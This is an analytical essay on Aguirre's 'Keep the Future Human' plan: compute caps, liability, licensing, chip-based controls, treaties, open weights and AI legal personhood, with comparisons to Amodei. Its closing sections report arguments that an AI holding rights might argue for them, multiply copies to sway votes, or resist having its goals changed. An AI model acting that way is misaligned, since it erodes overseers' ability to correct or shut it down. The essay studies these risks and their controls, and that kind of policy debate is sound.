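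Amodei denied the charge on 25 November. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), reported him as saying that the case against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. He distinguished giving up human will altogether from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving or designing cancer drugs. He also accused his rivals of talking about human control while selling products that automate just as much.

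The blogger Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects Amodei's denial. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community favours it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Most of the remarks that Mills collected do concern particular tasks. The remark about distributing resources comes closer to being about government, but Amodei offered it as one possibility and said that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

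Aguirre's account of delegation challenges Amodei's distinction even if Amodei's denial is sincere. A government that lets AI draft its budget, assess its enemies and recommend its laws has delegated only tasks, but its ministers may have very little left to decide. Anthropic is an early example of extensive delegation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI, already wrote more than 90% of its codebase in September. But writing code is very different from deciding what to build, and Anthropic says it would be unsafe to let Claude build its successor without meaningful human oversight.

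The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines. Aguirre says much the same about the whole AI race. Mowshowitz thinks the only way to avoid a handover to AI, without ending up with something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligent AI. He considers the computer scientist Boaz Barak's alternative, which is to keep people in charge by using well-aligned AI to watch other AI. By Mowshowitz's account, even that plan needs a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

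## How does he propose to keep humans in control, and would that spread power?

Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that goes into AI, make developers pay for the harm their most dangerous systems do, and license AI according to its risk. These measures could prevent AGI from concentrating power, but they wouldn't take away the power that AI companies already have. He has separate proposals for that, in much less detail.

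### The four measures

Aguirre relies on hardware because it's easier to control than software. Anyone can copy a program, but AI chips are expensive and extremely hard to make. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Governments could therefore enforce limits through a handful of companies.

The chips could help with enforcement too. A chip can sign messages with a secret key, which lets a supervisor time its replies. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the supervisor. A chip could also be designed to stop running unless it regularly received permission to continue.

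Aguirre first proposes that companies report the computation behind any model that takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train or runs at more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second (FLOP/s). He estimates that about 100 of the best chips of early 2025, worth $5 million in total, could together run at that speed. Companies would begin with quarterly estimates and later use the chips to certify the figures. If a company trained a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total would include the computation used to train the large one, so companies couldn't get around the rules that way.

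Aguirre would then cap the total computation that goes into a model's output, including training, at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. By his figures, about 10,000 of those chips, costing roughly $500 million, would reach the speed limit. At that speed, they would use up the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 116 days. No training run had reached the cap on total computation when he proposed it in March 2025, but a large company could already afford to reach it. If governments adopted the same cap now, they might have to stop work in progress as well as future plans.

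The third measure is strict liability for AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable. Suppose such a system runs a hospital and a patient dies because of its decision. Under strict liability, the family would only have to show that the system caused the death. Ordinary negligence law also requires them to show that somebody was at fault, which is hard when nobody understands how the system decided. Aguirre also wants liability to be "joint and several", so if a court awarded $2 million and the hospital could pay only $500,000, the family could collect the rest from the developer. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

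Developers could escape strict liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, that it uses at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow, or that it is safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes that companies would then choose to build tools. But liability does little to limit concentrated power. If an insurer replaced 5,000 clerks with AI, the clerks would lose their income, but they wouldn't have suffered an injury they could sue for.

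Licensing is the last measure. It depends on how many of the three properties a system has:

| AI system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on risk, plus controls such as a permanent off switch |
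| Over either cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. For autonomous systems, Aguirre wants it to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers already provide this in other fields where failures kill people, but nobody can yet do it for a large neural network. He would ban outright only systems above the caps. Companies could legally build AGI below the caps if they met this standard, but because none can yet, his proposal would in effect ban that too for now.

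### How long would the caps work?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and he admits that a fixed cap wouldn't be useful for long if the most capable AI improved as fast. At that rate, a training run three years later would need only about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (10<sup>27</sup> ÷ 2.5³) to match one that had used 10<sup>27</sup>.

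The table applies this rate to the 116-day run above, using his chip speeds and prices from early 2025.

| Years later | FLOP needed for the same result | Chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10,000 | $500 million |
| 1 | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4,000 | $200 million |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 640 | $32 million |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 100 | $5 million |

Better chips would bring the cost down further. The threshold for escaping strict liability, at most 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would also become less effective. After about two and a half years, a model of that size would match an earlier model at the cap.

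Aguirre answers that an international agency could lower the limits. But to hold AI at the same level for five years, the agency would have to lower the training cap to about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the level at which reporting starts. It would then be policing anyone with 100 good chips, when much of the plan's appeal is that it affects only a few large companies. He accepts that computation might eventually become a poor guide to risk and that governments would then have to regulate AI's capabilities instead, so the caps are best seen as a way to gain a few years.

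### Would stopping AGI spread power?

In *Engineering the future*, the ninth chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls closing the Gates the most important step against the concentration of power, since AGI could replace whole groups of people. Even if AGI is stopped, a few companies could still own the best tools and collect most of the profits, so he also suggests several other remedies.

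Aguirre wants governments and non-profit organisations to develop AI for the public, and gives Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as a model for the non-profits. Mozilla is a discouraging example because Google still dominates the browser market, even though Firefox gives people an alternative. A government developer could be much larger, but it would add to the power of the state, which is why he wants it under democratic oversight.

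AI companies could also pay the people whose writing, pictures and feedback they use for training. This would be fair, but it probably wouldn't change much. To use invented figures, if the companies earned $200 billion a year and split a tenth of it among a billion people, each person would get $20 a year.

Public shareholdings could involve more money. A government would tax AI companies, invest part of the revenue in their shares, and pay the dividends to its citizens. Aguirre notes that only some governments could tax these companies, and mentions a more radical fund that would belong to all of humanity. Either fund would spread income much more widely than control, because the fund's managers would vote the shares. A government that relied on the dividends would also have a reason to protect the companies it was supposed to regulate.

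His most original remedy is an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user first, as a lawyer must with a client. If you asked it to find you home insurance, it couldn't steer you towards an insurer because that insurer paid the assistant's maker a commission. Aguirre thinks assistants will otherwise become less loyal over time. This remedy addresses power more directly than the payments do, because it would help ordinary people bargain with companies and deal with officials. But it would work only if good assistants were widely available, and companies would have their own assistants too.

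None of this gives workers a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, wants more collective bargaining and a role for workers in AI research and development. Both would be useful additions to Aguirre's plan, at least while employers still need workers.

### Should anyone be able to download the best models?

Many people see open-weight models as the obvious remedy for concentrated power, because anyone can download, run and modify them, and no company can keep them to itself. A clinic could run its own copy of a model without sending patients' records to a supplier, and the supplier couldn't later raise the price or withdraw the model. Outside researchers could also study it.

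*Keep the Future Human* gives two arguments against relying on open models. First, users can remove most safeguards from a model once they have it. Someone who wants a chemical weapon now has to find chemists and persuade them to commit a serious crime, but a capable model without safeguards might do the chemists' work without refusing. Aguirre would therefore restrict the release of powerful models, as governments restrict information about nuclear weapons and explosives. Second, open alternatives haven't stopped Microsoft, Apple and Google from dominating operating systems.

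The safety argument is strong for models that could really help people make weapons, but it gives little reason to withhold weaker ones. The comparison with operating systems is less convincing. Linux, which is free and open, never displaced Windows on office computers, but it runs a large share of the world's servers, and companies that use it don't depend on Microsoft for them. Open models could similarly keep prices down and give customers an alternative without ending any company's dominance.

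Free models wouldn't spread computing power, though. A company with 10,000 chips can do far more with a free model than a clinic with two. Aguirre concedes in a note that any AI ability is likely to spread eventually, because it is useful software. Restrictions on release would give society time to prepare defences but probably couldn't keep an ability in a few hands forever.

### Who would control the controls?

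A system that can switch off dangerous AI could also switch off a political opponent's AI. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", since the government would have great influence over how people used it. He replies that this is much safer than a merger between the government and the leading AI companies, which some people advocate.

He also suggests ways to limit the supervisor's power. The supervisor would see how much computation a company used, but not its data or models, and anyone could inspect the monitoring software. Several supervisors could share the authority. If a model needed signatures from three of five supervisors, no single government could license it or shut it down. These are good safeguards, but the plan doesn't guarantee them. By default, the supervisor would be the company that sold the chips, which would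 give a firm such as NVIDIA a lot of power over its customers.

Licences might also protect today's leading companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. Aguirre's lower tiers reduce the problem, since a firm with a narrow tool might not have to do anything. He also says that AGI would be far worse for start-ups, because its owners would take over their markets. That may be true, but a small firm that wants to build a system strong in two of the properties would still have to pay for the audits.

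### What if rivals don't stop?

In Aguirre's example, the US government asks companies to pause any training above the cap, urges other countries to do the same, and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Members restrict exports of the best chips to countries that stay out.

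He also argues that a country would give up no advantage by stopping, because winning the race is worth nothing if nobody can control superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the US instead fund a project on the scale of the Apollo programme for secure and trustworthy AI. The project would develop the controls on chips, rewrite existing software to make it provably secure, and find ways to prove that an AI system has a working off switch.

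This reply is strong for superintelligence but weaker for roughly human-level AGI, which Aguirre accepts might be manageable. A country with millions of obedient AI workers could gain a real military and economic advantage before it lost control of anything. The treaty therefore has to be enforceable, but enforcement would get harder each year as the amount of computation in the table above falls, and harder still if a country that refused to join learned to make its own advanced chips.

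### Would people die waiting for cures?

Aguirre calls slower medical progress "a real cost" of his plan. He thinks AI tools would reduce the delay, because narrow AI can already do valuable science with little computation. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. He adds that cures would be of little use after a global war, and that if AGI has some unique benefit, almost everyone can still enjoy it later.

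People who die while AGI is delayed won't benefit from it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AGI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that Aguirre's plan delays it by ten years. Then 60 million people would die whom AGI would have saved, which is 0.75% of the 8 billion people alive. On these invented assumptions, waiting saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AGI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to 3.75 points. Someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous and that ten years of research would help a lot should still prefer to wait, but someone who doubts either of these has a serious reason not to.

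Under Aguirre's plan, the international agency could raise the caps if developers could prove their systems safe. He also leaves open the possibility that humanity as a whole might later decide to build a controllable form of AGI.

### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei of Anthropic favors regulating the development of powerful AI rather than stopping it. He made this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). In the November essay, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

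Aguirre and Amodei would both let a government forbid a dangerous training run. If nobody has shown that a run is dangerous, Amodei would let it go ahead, but Aguirre would still stop anything above the caps and make the developer of any smaller AGI prove that it was safe. Amodei's wait between generations also limits how fast AI progresses but not how far. Even with a 90-day wait, a company could get through four generations in a year.

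Amodei's course is better for anyone who thinks companies can learn to control AGI as they build it, because the benefits would arrive sooner. It does less about the concentration of power, which safety tests don't address, so it would also need taxes, competition law or public ownership. Aguirre's plan needs those policies too, but people would have more bargaining power while arguing for them.

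### From the essay to a campaign

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for Aguirre's general ideas but mostly left out the numbers. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and five Nobel laureates.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March. Unions, religious groups, and conservative and progressive organisations worked out its 33 principles at a series of workshops, according to the institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). The declaration now has 908 individual signatories, including Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising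 campaign, which began in five states.

The declaration opposes AI monopolies and calls for the benefits of AI to be shared broadly. It would prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely, and strong public support. But it doesn't limit computation or ban AGI. Its duty of loyalty is also narrower than Aguirre's, covering AI only in fields such as medicine, law and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. This vagueness probably helped the coalition grow. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has signed the declaration, and he might have found that harder if it had included Aguirre's caps.

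A poll of 1,004 likely voters accompanies the declaration. In it, 80% chose human control with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The choice was rather one-sided, since few people would say they didn't want humans in charge. The poll also found that 69% want superintelligence prohibited until somebody proves it safe. That is better evidence of support for Aguirre, though it doesn't show support for any particular cap.

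### Should AI have rights?

The declaration also opposes legal personhood for AI, Aguirre's latest subject. He and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published a paper on it, *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), on 2 December 2026, the day the Future of Life Institute released its podcast *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. They distinguish two kinds of person. Humans are natural persons, with rights that nobody can take away. Companies are "juristic" persons, to which the law gives some of the same rights for convenience.

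They argue that an AI would need to be conscious to deserve the first kind of personhood, and that current neural networks probably aren't conscious, because of how they work. Even a conscious AI might not qualify. A human being is one lasting subject who feels pleasure and pain, but a single AI model can run as many copies at once, and it isn't clear which of them would be the person.

Their practical objection is about control. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel argues that rights exist to free their holder from control, so giving them to AI means losing some control over it. For example, in a town with 10,000 voters, an AI that could vote would need only 10,001 copies to win every election.

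Companies run by AI are a more immediate possibility than votes for AI. According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run by itself. The agent could then use the company's rights, including the right to spend money on influencing elections. This is the most convincing part of their case because it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. They want a human to control every AI system, and they want AI systems registered, with decisions that people can read in court. They also recommend designing AI to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying it rights would not wrong it.

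Their claim that almost any right would start a slide towards full personhood is harder to accept. Laws against cruelty protect dogs without letting them own property. Hoel points out that AI, unlike a company, can argue for its own rights. That also sets AI apart from dogs, but legislators can still refuse what it asks for.

Alexander and Simon (2026) had already argued, in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, that rights needn't prevent people from switching AI off. They suppose that some future AI is a legal person with a right to go on existing, and conclude that American law would still allow a compulsory off switch in almost every case that matters for safety, provided that it suspended the system and saved its state instead of deleting it. That is a good answer to the fear that rights would make shutdown illegal, but it doesn't settle whether people could still change the system's goals,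 which Aguirre also counts as part of control. A legal person might object much more strongly to having its goals changed than to being paused.
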